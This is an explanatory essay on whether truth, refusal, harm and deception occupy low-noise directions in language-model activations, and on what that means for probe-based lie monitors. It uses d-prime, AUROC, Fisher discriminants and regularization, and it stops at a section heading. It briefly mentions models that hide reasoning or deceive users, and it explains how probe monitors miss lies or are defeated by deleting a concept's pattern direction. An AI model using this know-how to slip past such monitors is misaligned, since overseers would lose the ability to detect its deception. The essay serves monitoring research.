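# Do safety-relevant concepts occupy low-noise directions in language model representations?

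## What a low-noise direction is

For each token (a word or piece of a word), a large language model computes a long list of numbers at every stage of processing. AI safety researchers search these lists for information that the model's written answers may not reveal, such as whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful, or whether the model is deceiving its user. Their simplest tool is the linear probe, a classifier that bases its decision on a weighted sum of the numbers. The weights define a direction in the space of all such lists, and the sum measures how far a given list lies along that direction.

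A probe used to detect lies must score lies high and honest answers low consistently, not just on average. Honest answers differ in subject, length and tone. If those differences also change the score, some honest answers will score as high as a typical lie, and a monitor built on the probe will raise false alarms or miss lies. The noise in the score is its spread among examples of the same kind. A low-noise direction is one along which this spread is small compared with the spread along a typical direction. Whether truthfulness, refusal, harmfulness and deception occupy such directions is an empirical question, and the answer affects how much anyone should trust such a monitor.

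### Activations and directions

Researchers look inside the model because its text can mislead. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note that models can reason without writing the reasoning down, and may learn to produce innocuous text strategically. Probes also need only a fraction of the compute of a second model used as a monitor, according to Bajwa and Poesio (2026) in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

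The numbers usually come from the residual stream, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Every layer then adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The running sum at a given layer and token is an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that appears in many of these studies, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A sentence of ten tokens therefore yields 320 activations, and the researcher must choose among them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses the final token, because attention lets that position gather information from the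 whole text. Other studies average over all tokens of the model's answer.

The activation h is a vector with d coordinates. A direction u is a vector of length one in the same d-dimensional space. The score is the projection u·h, the sum of the products of the matching coordinates of u and h.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than today's chat models. Arditi and colleagues trace it to papers by Mikolov and colleagues (2013) and Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016). *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) applied it to the truth of factual statements in Llama-2. These studies used models that are now several generations old, and later evidence complicates the idea. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that some features need more than one dimension, and that more than 800 mutually perpendicular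 directions can each make a model write code.

### Truth, refusal and deception as directions

Truth is the clearest example. Poulis and colleagues take about 1,600 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, and collect the activation at the closing full stop. At each layer they fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable, and they call the resulting vector that layer's truth direction. A direction can also be used to steer a model, which means changing its behavior by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) steers a model that has to answer "Yes" or "No" to short factual statements. It adds a candidate truth direction while the model processes a false statement, to shift the answer from "No" towards "Yes".

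*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a refusal direction in the usual way. It averages the last-token activations for 450 harmful requests and for 450 harmless ones, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length one. When Arditi and colleagues added such a vector to the activations of Google's Gemma 7B and asked for three benefits of yoga, the model refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The term "the refusal direction" is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and reports that they differ by category. Harmfulness is a separate concept from refusal. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions, where 1 would mean the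 same direction and 0 a right angle.

Deception is harder to isolate, since a lie and an honest answer normally differ in their words. Natarajan and colleagues therefore place the same words, "The blue whale is the", after an instruction to play an honest person and after an instruction to play a deceptive one. They leave out the last five tokens of the sentence so that the probe cannot rely on whether the finished statement is true. Any difference between the two sets of activations must then come from the instruction. Bajwa and Poesio use the same design with an unfinished sentence about Pluto, and they steer with the directions they find. In their setup, a steering coefficient of +1 moves the average honest activation exactly onto the average deceptive one.

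### The gap and the noise

Two quantities describe how well a direction u separates two classes. The first is the gap g between the average scores of the classes. It is the projection onto u of the mean difference m₁ − m₀, where m₁ is the average activation of the examples that have the concept and m₀ is the average of those that lack it.

The within-class covariance, W, describes the spread around these averages. To compute it, subtract from every activation the average of its own class, multiply the deviations together for each pair of coordinates, and average the products over all examples. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) defines it this way for any number of classes. With two classes, W is the average of the two class covariances, each weighted by the share of examples in that class. The within-class variance of the score along u is then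 uᵀWu, and its square root, s, is the within-class standard deviation. Dividing the gap by the noise gives d-prime:

d-prime = g / s

A d-prime of 2 means that the class averages lie two within-class standard deviations apart.

The result depends on the method used to choose the direction. The mean difference gives the largest gap between class means of any unit vector, but it doesn't account for noise. The Fisher discriminant, W⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), has the largest d-prime because it tilts away from noisy directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, reports that the mean difference, a covariance-corrected version of it and a logistic regression all separated the classes cleanly, yet the average cosines between them ranged from only 0.02 to 0.30. A statement about the noise along "the truth direction" therefore means little until the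 method is known. Low noise along a Fisher discriminant is partly a product of the method, which favors low-noise directions, so low noise along a mean difference would be more informative about the model.

### Why low noise can go with high variance

Much of the literature reports total variance, computed over all examples with the labels ignored. Total variance and noise are different things, and a short calculation shows how they relate. The distance of an example's score from the overall average is the sum of two parts: its distance from its class average, and the distance of that class average from the overall average. Square this sum and average over all examples. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from a class average cancel within the class. If p is the share of examples that have the concept, what remains is

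total variance along u = s² + p(1 − p)g²

where s² is the within-class variance and p(1 − p)g² the between-class variance. With classes of equal size the latter is g²/4. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) states the same decomposition for whole covariance matrices, with variation measured from zero instead of from the overall average.

Suppose that the within-class variance is 1 along an average direction and 0.5 along the mean difference, and that the class means are 3 apart. The total variance along the mean difference is then 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75. This direction has half the noise of an average one but well over twice its total variance. It is therefore low-noise but not low-variance, if "low-variance" is kept, as seems best, for directions with small total variance.

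Under the same formula, a direction can have high total variance because the gap between the classes is wide or because the examples of each class scatter widely along it. A probe along the direction performs badly in the second case. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate along the two directions of largest total variance, in datasets constructed to vary little in anything except truth. A wide gap is enough to produce that separation, whatever the noise, so we can't infer the noise from total variance without also knowing the gap.

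### From d-prime to the number of lies caught

Studies of probes seldom report d-prime. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, one can be computed from the other. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative score is itself normal, with mean g and variance 2s². The chance that it exceeds zero is

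AUROC = Φ(d-prime / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The supplement to *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) contains the proof, including the case of unequal variances, where the sum of the two variances replaces 2s².

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a ranking. Most of a deployed model's answers are presumably honest, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, and researchers often set the threshold so that only 1% of negatives exceed it. The share of positives above that threshold is the detection rate at 1% false alarms. It equals Φ(d-prime − 2.33) when both classes are normal with equal variance, which follows from the formula in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* (Irwin and Hautus, 2015). The table applies these formulas, and its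 last column gives the share of the total variance along the direction that comes from the gap between the class means when the classes are of equal size.

| d-prime | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Part of variance due to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 3% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 9% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 80% |
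| 5 | 0.9998 | 99.6% | 86% |

Under these assumptions, the monitor misses more than 60% of the lies despite its AUROC of 0.92. AUROC also changes little near its maximum. When d-prime rises from 3 to 4, AUROC rises by only 0.015, while the share of missed lies falls from 25% to 5%. For this reason, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, convert AUROC back into d-prime when they compare strong probes, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a deception probe's detection rate at 1% false alarms alongside its AUROC.

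Real scores may not be normally distributed, which affects the detection rate more than AUROC. The 1% threshold lies in the upper tail of the honest answers' scores. If a few kinds of honest text score unusually high, they raise the threshold and lower the detection rate but barely change AUROC. The table therefore gives only orders of magnitude, and the actual detection rate still has to be measured.

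### Small compared with what

A raw variance is uninformative because the scale of activations differs enormously between models. Sadeghi and Becker calculate the average within-class variance per dimension at one layer of each of three models, and find about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

The variance share is the variance along a direction divided by the sum of the variances over all d dimensions, which removes the scale. The shares of any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so their average is 1/d, which is also the expected share of a direction drawn at random. For d = 4,096 this baseline is about 0.024%, so a share of 1% is some forty times the baseline. The baseline is the same for total variance and within-class variance, but only the within-class share measures noise. Poulis and colleagues use total variance, which includes the gap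 between the classes, when they compute the share that a truth direction captures.

A direction can have less variance than average and still have more than most principal components. The first principal component of a dataset is the direction of largest total variance, the next is the direction of largest variance perpendicular to it, and so on through all d dimensions. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, describe activations from a deception dataset by their first 100 components. If, hypothetically, the first 100 of 4,096 components carried 90% of the variance, the others would each carry about 0.0025% on average, a tenth of the 1/d baseline. A concept direction with a share of 0.01% would then have less variance than a random direction has on average, but more than most principal components. Whether it counts as low-noise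 depends on the comparison, so a study has to name its baseline.

Principal components can also be used to find a concept direction, which can cause confusion. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a method that computes the difference within each matched pair of examples, subtracts the average difference, and takes the first principal component of the remainders. This component is the direction along which the differences vary most. It need not resemble the average difference, and it is not a principal component of the activations.

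Poulis and colleagues compare layers using another common statistic, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance over all dimensions together. This ratio is a poor measure of any single direction. If one direction has a d-prime of 4 and the other 4,095 have ordinary noise and no difference between class means, the ratio is about 0.001, even though a probe along that one direction would detect nearly every positive example.

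Small samples can make noise look lower than it is. With 450 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions, the deviations from the class averages span at most 898 dimensions, and the measured noise is exactly zero along every direction perpendicular to those. This is the case in Sadeghi and Becker's data. A fair measurement of noise therefore requires examples that were not used to find the direction.

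### Three questions

Whether safety-relevant concepts occupy low-noise directions involves three questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others. Is the within-class variance along these directions small compared with the gap between the classes? Is it smaller than the variance along a random or typical direction in the same model? Do the classes stay separated on different data?

A probe can detect a concept well whenever the noise is small relative to the gap, even if the direction is not low-noise. A gap of 4 with a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 both give a d-prime of 4, so a probe performs equally well on either. If 1 is the ordinary standard deviation in that model, only the direction with the smaller gap is low-noise. Comparing a probe's accuracy with that of random directions does not distinguish these cases either. Nguyen and colleagues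 ran this control for a probe that distinguishes test prompts from real use, and the random directions reached an AUROC of 0.517, against 0.816 for the mean difference. The control shows that not every direction would have done as well, but not whether the mean difference has lower noise than other directions or only a larger gap.

The gap and the noise depend on the dataset as well as the direction, so both can change when the data does. Noise that is low on sentences written to one template can be higher in real conversations, which vary much more. The gap can shrink if the probe learned a feature that accompanied lying only in its training data, and Yoo and Skapars start from the observation that probes may fail to transfer. Both classes can also shift along the direction by the same amount. This leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but it changes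 the error rates at a fixed threshold. If scores are normally distributed and all rise by one standard deviation, a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers will flag about 9%.

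## What statistical theory predicts about probes and low-variance directions

The common procedures for fitting a probe favor low- or high-variance directions for reasons that have nothing to do with language models. The same biases would appear with flower measurements or brain scans. Interpreting low variance along a probe as a fact about the model therefore requires knowing these biases.

### The Fisher discriminant

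In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher wanted to tell iris species apart by the length and width of their sepals and petals. He asked which weighted sum of these four measurements maximizes the difference between the species means relative to the standard deviation within species (quoted in Mardia, 2023, *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*). In other words, he wanted the direction with the largest d-prime.

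Write δ for the mean difference m₁ − m₀ and w for the vector of weights. The gap is w·δ and the within-class variance is wᵀWw, so

d-prime² = (w·δ)² / (wᵀWw)

Rescaling w doesn't change the ratio, so only the direction of w matters. To find the best direction, we can switch to coordinates in which the noise is the same in every direction, by setting v = W^(1/2)w. The denominator becomes v·v, and the numerator becomes (v·(W^(−1/2)δ))². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is largest when v is parallel to W^(−1/2)δ. In the original coordinates, this means w ∝ W⁻¹δ, the Fisher discriminant, and the maximum d-prime² is δᵀW⁻¹δ.

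The Fisher discriminant favours low-variance directions, which is easiest to see along the principal axes of W, the perpendicular axes along which within-class deviations are uncorrelated. Let δᵢ be the gap between the class means along axis i and sᵢ² the within-class variance there. The mean difference gives this axis the weight δᵢ, and the Fisher discriminant gives it δᵢ/sᵢ². For the same gap, the Fisher discriminant gives an axis with a tenth of the standard deviation a hundred times the weight. The squared d-primes of the axes add up to the squared d-prime of the whole space, so in thousands of dimensions many tiny gaps on very low-variance axes can contribute more to the total than one wide gap on a high-variance axis.

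Sadeghi and Becker note that if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no score computed from the activation has a higher AUROC than its projection onto the Fisher discriminant, and logistic regression would find the same direction given unlimited data. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant coincide when the within-class noise is equal in all directions. They also coincide if δ lies along one of the principal axes of W.

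### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the class means differ by 2 along a high-variance axis, where the within-class variance is 16, and by 1 along a low-variance axis, where it is 0.25. The mean difference is then (2, 1). Along this direction, the class means are √5, or 2.24, apart, and the within-class variance is (4 × 16 + 1 × 0.25)/5 = 12.85, a standard deviation of 3.58. A probe along this direction therefore performs poorly, with a d-prime of 0.62 and an AUROC of 0.67.

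The Fisher discriminant is (2/16, 1/0.25) = (0.125, 4), which puts 32 times as much weight on the low-variance axis as on the high-variance one. The gap along the discriminant is 1.06, less than half of what it was, but the standard deviation is 0.52. As a result, d-prime rises to 2.06 and AUROC to 0.93.

The average within-class variance of the two axes is 8.1. The mean-difference direction is noisier than average, with a variance of 12.85. The Fisher discriminant direction for the same data has a variance of 0.27, a thirtieth of the average.

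If we apply both directions unchanged to new texts in which the variance along the quiet axis is 4 instead of 0.25, the AUROC of the mean difference stays at about 0.67, while that of the Fisher discriminant falls to about 0.65, erasing its entire gain. The Fisher discriminant does even worse at a fixed threshold. A threshold that let through 1% of negatives on the old texts now lets through about 27% with the Fisher discriminant, compared with 1.2% with the mean difference.

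This shift was picked to hurt the Fisher discriminant. If the variance along the loud axis rises from 16 to 64 instead, the mean difference's AUROC drops to 0.59, while the Fisher discriminant's stays at 0.91. In theory, then, correcting for noise helps as long as the axes that were quiet in training stay quiet. They may not, because new data usually bring kinds of variation that the training set lacked, and the same added noise does far more harm on a quiet axis. Adding 3.75 to the variance multiplies it by 16 on the quiet axis but raises it by less than a quarter on the loud axis.

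### Regularization

Sadeghi and Becker study a family of directions that runs from one method to the other:

w ∝ (W + λI)⁻¹δ

I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The weight on axis i becomes δᵢ/(sᵢ² + λ). Where λ is small compared with the within-class variance, this is close to the Fisher weight. As λ grows beyond all the variances, the denominators become nearly equal and the direction approaches the mean difference. Once an axis's variance is much smaller than λ, reducing it further adds almost no weight. The table shows how the direction changes with λ in the two-dimensional example.

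| Direction | Gap | Within-class standard deviation | AUROC, original texts | AUROC, quiet axis noisier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher discriminant (λ = 0) | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| λ = 1 | 1.28 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| λ = 8.1, the average variance | 1.96 | 2.32 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Mean difference (λ → ∞) | 2.24 | 3.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On the new texts, the best of these is in the middle of the family. It does about as well as a Fisher discriminant fitted to the new texts from scratch, which reaches only 0.69.

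In practice, regularization is necessary when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because the measured noise is then zero along many directions and the estimated W has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker show that in this case, as λ approaches zero, the family approaches the part of δ that lies outside the span of the within-class deviations, rather than the Fisher discriminant. All training examples of a class have the same score along that direction, so the d-prime on the training data is infinite, but the scores of new examples will vary.

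Adding λI replaces the zeros with a positive number. The result is, up to scale, a weighted average of the estimated W and a covariance with the same total variance spread evenly over all dimensions. The two have equal weight when λ is the average within-class variance per dimension. Logistic regression needs a penalty for a similar reason. With fewer examples than dimensions, a plane can usually separate the training classes perfectly. In that case, as the penalty approaches zero, the direction of the fitted weights approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, which may differ from Fisher's direction.

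### Weights and patterns

The weights that best read a concept from a model's activations don't necessarily point in the direction the concept moves those activations. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with brain recordings. Suppose one channel records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are +1 and −1. The second channel's weight is as large as the first's even though it contains no signal, so a large weight doesn't show where the signal is.

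Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the trace that the signal leaves across the channels a pattern. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. The pattern itself would amplify the signal best, but the need for suppression pulls the filter towards a right angle with the strongest sources of noise. In another of their examples, the class means differ by 3 on one channel and not at all on a second, whose noise is negatively correlated with that of the first. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its score has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

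A filter's weights w can be converted back into its pattern, which is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the total covariance of the data. Σw lists the covariance of each coordinate with the score. For the Fisher discriminant, whose weights are W⁻¹δ, the pattern is always the mean difference δ, up to scale. This is because the total covariance is W + p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where p is again the share of examples that have the concept, and multiplying it by W⁻¹δ gives δ plus a multiple of δ. In the two-dimensional example, the weights (0.125, 4) give a multiple of (2, 1). *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) restates the result for variables that only help to cancel noise, saying that the conversion completely removes their influence when the discriminant is unregularized.

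*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares deleting the pattern direction from a neural network's activations with deleting the filter direction. No linear probe can read the concept once the pattern direction is gone. Deleting the filter direction disables only one particular probe, and another can recover the concept from what is left. In the two-dimensional example, deleting the Fisher discriminant leaves 1.97 of the original gap of 2.24.

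Low variance along a filter means that the concept can be read from a low-variance part of the activation space. It doesn't show that the concept itself moves activations along a low-variance direction, which only low variance along the pattern would show.

### How sampling noise produces large weights

A probe can also end up in quiet directions where there is nothing to read. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show this for probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, instead of a class. They describe the activations by their principal components, whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset, so that the best weight for each component can be found separately. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along one component and fⱼ the target, both with their averages subtracted. The fit minimizes

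Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

over the n examples. The penalty λw² makes this ridge regression, and λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ, and dividing by n gives

w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of the coordinate with the target in the sample. The variance in this formula is total variance, since a continuous target has no classes to be within.

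Even if a component has no true relation to the target, its covariance with the target in a sample of n examples is not exactly zero. The typical size of this covariance is σσ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Ordinary least squares divides the covariance by σ², so the typical weight is σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

When a linear probe is fitted without regularization to 8,000 examples and a target with standard deviation 1, a component with standard deviation 2 and a true correlation of 0.5 with the target gets a weight of 0.25. An irrelevant component with standard deviation 0.01 gets a weight of about 1.1 from sampling noise alone. A residual stream may have thousands of irrelevant components. A ridge penalty of λ/n = 0.1 reduces the weight on the relevant component only to 0.24, but reduces the weight on the irrelevant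 one to about 0.001.

Statisticians have known about this instability for decades, usually as a problem for prediction, but it affects the probe's direction more drastically than its predictions. An irrelevant component adds noise to the score equal to its weight times its standard deviation σ. The weight scales as 1/σ, so σ cancels, and each irrelevant component adds a variance of about σ_f²/n to the score, whatever its own variance. Low-variance components can therefore dominate the probe's direction without dominating its errors. Emneby and colleagues accordingly warn that accuracy on held-out data may not reveal the problem. In their experiments, on birth years in Llama-2-7B and on a small transformer trained on a hidden Markov model, interventions along unregularized probes barely changed the output.

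Two of the symptoms they list can be checked without an intervention. An irrelevant component's covariance with the target should be no larger than its standard error, and it should not reappear in a separate sample. If a low-variance component's covariance is larger than its standard error and does reappear, the component is related to the target, though the model may not use it. In the hidden Markov experiment, the data contained every possible sequence, so there was no sampling error, and the probe still put most of its weight on a component with almost no variance.

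The derivation covers least squares on a continuous target. Most probes for deception or harm are logistic regressions, and Emneby and colleagues leave the theory for those to future work. The derivation does carry over to the Fisher discriminant. For two classes of equal size, as Fel and colleagues note, a least-squares fit to the labels has the direction Σ⁻¹δ, which is the same direction as W⁻¹δ. The argument doesn't assume anything about where the real signal is, so an unregularized probe drifts toward low-variance directions whether the model represents the concept in a high-variance direction or a low-variance one.

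### A dial between prediction and variance

As the ridge penalty λ grows, a probe's weights become proportional to the covariance between the activations and the target, so a high-variance component unrelated to the target still gets no weight. For two classes, this limit is again the mean difference. To make a probe follow the directions of largest variance, a researcher has to reward variance explicitly, as continuum regression does. Fel and colleagues take this method from a 1990 paper by Stone and Brooks.

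Let V be the total variance along a direction and R² the squared correlation between the score and the class label. With classes of equal size,

R² = g² / 4V

This is the part of the variance that comes from the gap, so it equals d-prime²/(d-prime² + 4) and rises and falls with d-prime. The formula also says that g² = 4R²V. Since the mean difference has the widest gap of all directions, it is the direction that maximizes the product of predictive power and variance. Continuum regression maximizes

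R² × V^γ

and γ works as a dial. At γ = 0 variance counts for nothing and the result is the Fisher discriminant. At γ = 1 it is the mean difference. As γ grows further, the labels matter less and less and the direction turns towards the first principal component.

In the two-dimensional example, the Fisher discriminant has an R² of 0.52 and a total variance of 0.55. The mean difference has an R² of 0.09 and a variance of 14.1, and the first principal component has an R² of 0.06 and a variance of 17.0. The mean difference is therefore also biased towards high-variance directions compared with the Fisher discriminant, which is the best detector.

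### What matched pairs cancel

Many datasets in this field consist of matched pairs, such as the same sentence placed once after an honest instruction and once after a deceptive one. Subtracting one text's activation from the other's removes whatever the two texts share. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) reports that a matched pair cancels the shared computation almost exactly, whereas subtracting the average over a hundred unrelated English sentences cancels only generic style. Shared features such as topic and format presumably also account for much of the variance in activations. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) raises the concern that subtraction may therefore bias the estimated direction towards low-variance directions.

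Matching changes the direction of the mean difference only through the choice of texts, because averaging the paired differences gives the same vector as subtracting the two averages. If harmful requests in ordinary traffic also differ from harmless ones in topic, the mean difference includes topic in an unmatched dataset but not in a matched one. Matching also reduces sampling error, which is largest along high-variance axes. In the two-dimensional example with 100 unmatched texts per class, the estimated gap along the high-variance axis has a standard error of 0.57. If 15 of the 16 units of variance there come from content that a pair shares, matching cuts the standard error to 0.14. Unmatched estimates stray much further towards high-variance directions by chance, so part of what looks like a bias towards low-variance directions is the removal of this error.

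The variance is easier to get wrong, because taking paired differences cancels the content that the two texts share. Half the variance of the differences is the noise that remains, which in the example is 1 along the loud axis if the quiet axis has no shared content. A discriminant fitted to these differences has an apparent d-prime of 2.83. But a monitor receives one text at a time, with no partner to subtract, and the same direction then has a d-prime of 0.97. To measure the noise that matters for a monitor, a study has to use single activations.

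*Concepts Whisper* tests for the artifact with two methods that involve no subtraction, and both still place concepts away from the high-variance directions. The first, logistic regression, is a weak check because it itself favours low-variance directions. The second uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Fel and colleagues class the encoder, which detects an entry, as a filter and the decoder, which writes it back, as a pattern, so only the decoder's directions would avoid the objection to logistic regression.

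### What a low variance along a probe is evidence of

A probe's direction can thus have low variance because of the fitting method, and a comparison with random directions will not reveal this. A better baseline is the same procedure applied to shuffled labels, which contain no concept to find. Suppose that half of several thousand axes have a variance of 16 and the other half 0.25, so that the variance along a random direction is about 8.1. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted to shuffled labels, with many more examples than dimensions, gives each axis a typical squared weight inversely proportional to its variance. The variance along the probe's direction is then about the harmonic mean of the axis variances, which is 0.49, or about a sixteenth of the variance along a random direction.

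A mean difference between shuffled classes has the opposite bias, toward high-variance directions. It consists only of sampling error, whose typical square on axis i is proportional to sᵢ², so the variance along it is about Σsᵢ⁴/Σsᵢ², here 15.8. If the mean difference for a real concept has lower variance than a random direction, measured on single held-out activations, the procedure is not a plausible explanation, although the selection of the texts may still be.

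### Why a model might use quiet or loud directions

If such a result appeared, one proposed explanation starts from the superposition hypothesis. As Pham and colleagues summarize it, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, but this is workable because few features are active at once. In their formal version, an activation is a sum of features, each a strength fₖ times a unit direction, plus random noise. If the strengths are independent, the within-class variance of the score along one feature's direction is the sum of that feature's own variance, every other feature's variance times the squared cosine between the two directions, and the variance of the random noise. A later layer could therefore read a concept more reliably from a direction that overlaps little with strongly varying features, so training might move important concepts into low-noise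 directions to reduce interference.

Fel and colleagues suggest the opposite, that the directions a readout uses are ones that carry variance. If a later layer takes a weighted sum of the activation, a concept that moves the activation only slightly needs large weights to have any effect, so concepts on which the output depends should move it a good deal. In an experiment with an image model, they trained classifiers to tell land birds from water birds on photographs in which the background always matched the bird. They penalized any reliance on the background along a chosen direction, then measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Directions from the Fisher end of the continuum did worst, at 61% to 63%. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, stayed level between about 1 and 2, and fell once the direction neared the first principal component. This is one dataset and one vision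 model, and the penalty is not a test of monitoring. The result is consistent with the birth-year experiment of Emneby and colleagues, where the effective direction had far more variance than the unregularized probe's and far less than the top principal component's.

Both proposals are only hypotheses. Fel and colleagues themselves observe that training does not favor either of two features that lower the loss equally well, so there may be no general rule. The proposals are compatible, since interference depends on within-class variance and influence depends on the gap between classes. A direction with a wide gap and little noise around it would serve both purposes, and its total variance would be high in a balanced dataset.

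The variance along a concept's direction could be low in ordinary text simply because the concept is rare. If a fraction p of texts have the concept, and the means of texts with and without it differ by g along that direction, the difference adds p(1 − p)g² to the total variance. With a gap of 4, this comes to 4 when half the texts have the concept and 0.016 when one in a thousand does. The same direction could therefore have some of the highest variance in a laboratory dataset and some of the lowest in everyday use, even if the model represents the concept along the same direction in both.

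## How much variance lies along measured concept directions

Researchers have fitted directions for truth, harmful requests and a large set of safety concepts. Within a class, activations appear to vary more along these directions than along an average direction. Few studies report this within-class variance. The others report total variance, an angle to a leading component or a position in a spectrum, usually alongside an AUROC. If the scores are roughly normal, we can convert the AUROC to d-prime and use that to estimate the within-class variance. One large study places concepts in a low-variance region, but it measures variance in the model's output vocabulary, not in its activations.

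### Truth

Poulis and colleagues report the share of total variance along a truth direction for each of nine tasks, using layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the final token of the sentence. They find each direction by fitting a logistic regression to 70% of the examples. They also report the largest share along any direction perpendicular to the truth direction. Their simple, negated and joined statements about cities come from Marks and Tegmark, whose plots of Llama-2 representations had shown that truth lines up with the top principal components. The table adds numerical measurements for a newer model. Its last two columns are calculated from the shares.

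| Task | Share along truth direction | Largest perpendicular share | Truth share as a multiple of 1/4096 | d-prime at which noise would be average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 17.0% | 29.3% | 697 | 53 |
| One negated fact | 13.6% | 8.5% | 558 | 47 |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% | 1,200 | 69 |
| Counting over two cities | 3.3% | 11.6% | 134 | 23 |
| Counting over five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% | 46 | 13 |
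| Counting for two countries over six cities | 1.1% | 34.8% | 43 | 13 |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% | 41 | 13 |
| Arithmetic, two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% | 27 | 10 |
| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% | 20 | 9 |

A 0.5% share of the variance is 20 times the average over 4,096 dimensions. Shares along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 100%, so at most 204 of the 4,096 principal components can have as much variance as the direction for three-operation arithmetic. For negated and joined facts, the truth direction has more variance than any direction perpendicular to it.

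The average of 1/4096 is a lenient baseline because each arithmetic dataset has only 1,000 examples, so its activations span at most 999 dimensions and have zero measured variance in the rest. The average share across the dimensions with any variance is 0.1%, and the smallest truth share is about five times that. None of the nine directions has low variance by either baseline.

A concept direction's share of total variance reveals little about noise. The share is 1.0% for one-operation arithmetic and 1.1% for counting over five cities. Yet correct and incorrect equations form separable groups, while true and false counting statements are almost indistinguishable in the paper's plots.

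For counting over five cities, the AUROC of 0.82 corresponds to a d-prime of 1.3. If the classes are of equal size, the gap between the class means accounts for 30% of the variance along the direction, and noise accounts for the other 70%. This noise is 0.8% of the total variance, or about 32 times the average share per dimension (16 times if only the dimensions with measured variance count).

An AUROC close to 1 doesn't determine d-prime, so we can't make the same split for the simple factual tasks. The last column instead gives the d-prime at which the noise would fall to the average, √(4(m − 1)), where m is the multiple in the column before it. For single facts, the two classes would have to lie 53 standard deviations apart, which would be extraordinary even for a probe that makes almost no errors. For three-operation arithmetic, a d-prime of 9 would be enough, but such a probe would essentially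 never rank a wrong equation above a right one, and the plots show right and wrong equations intermixed.

This result is more convincing because the noise is above average even though two effects should make it look smaller than it would be for a monitor. Logistic regression favors low-noise directions, and most of the examples behind these shares were used to train the probe, whose scores tend to be less noisy on training examples than on new text.

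The shares of variance fall as the task gets harder, mainly because the gap shrinks. If the probe for single facts has a d-prime of 4, the gap contributes 13.6% of the total variance and the noise 3.4%. For counting over five cities, the figures are 0.3% and 0.8%. The gap's contribution is about forty times smaller and the noise's about four times smaller, so an easily read truth direction in this model stands out for its wide gap rather than for unusually low noise.

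### How the truth share changes with depth

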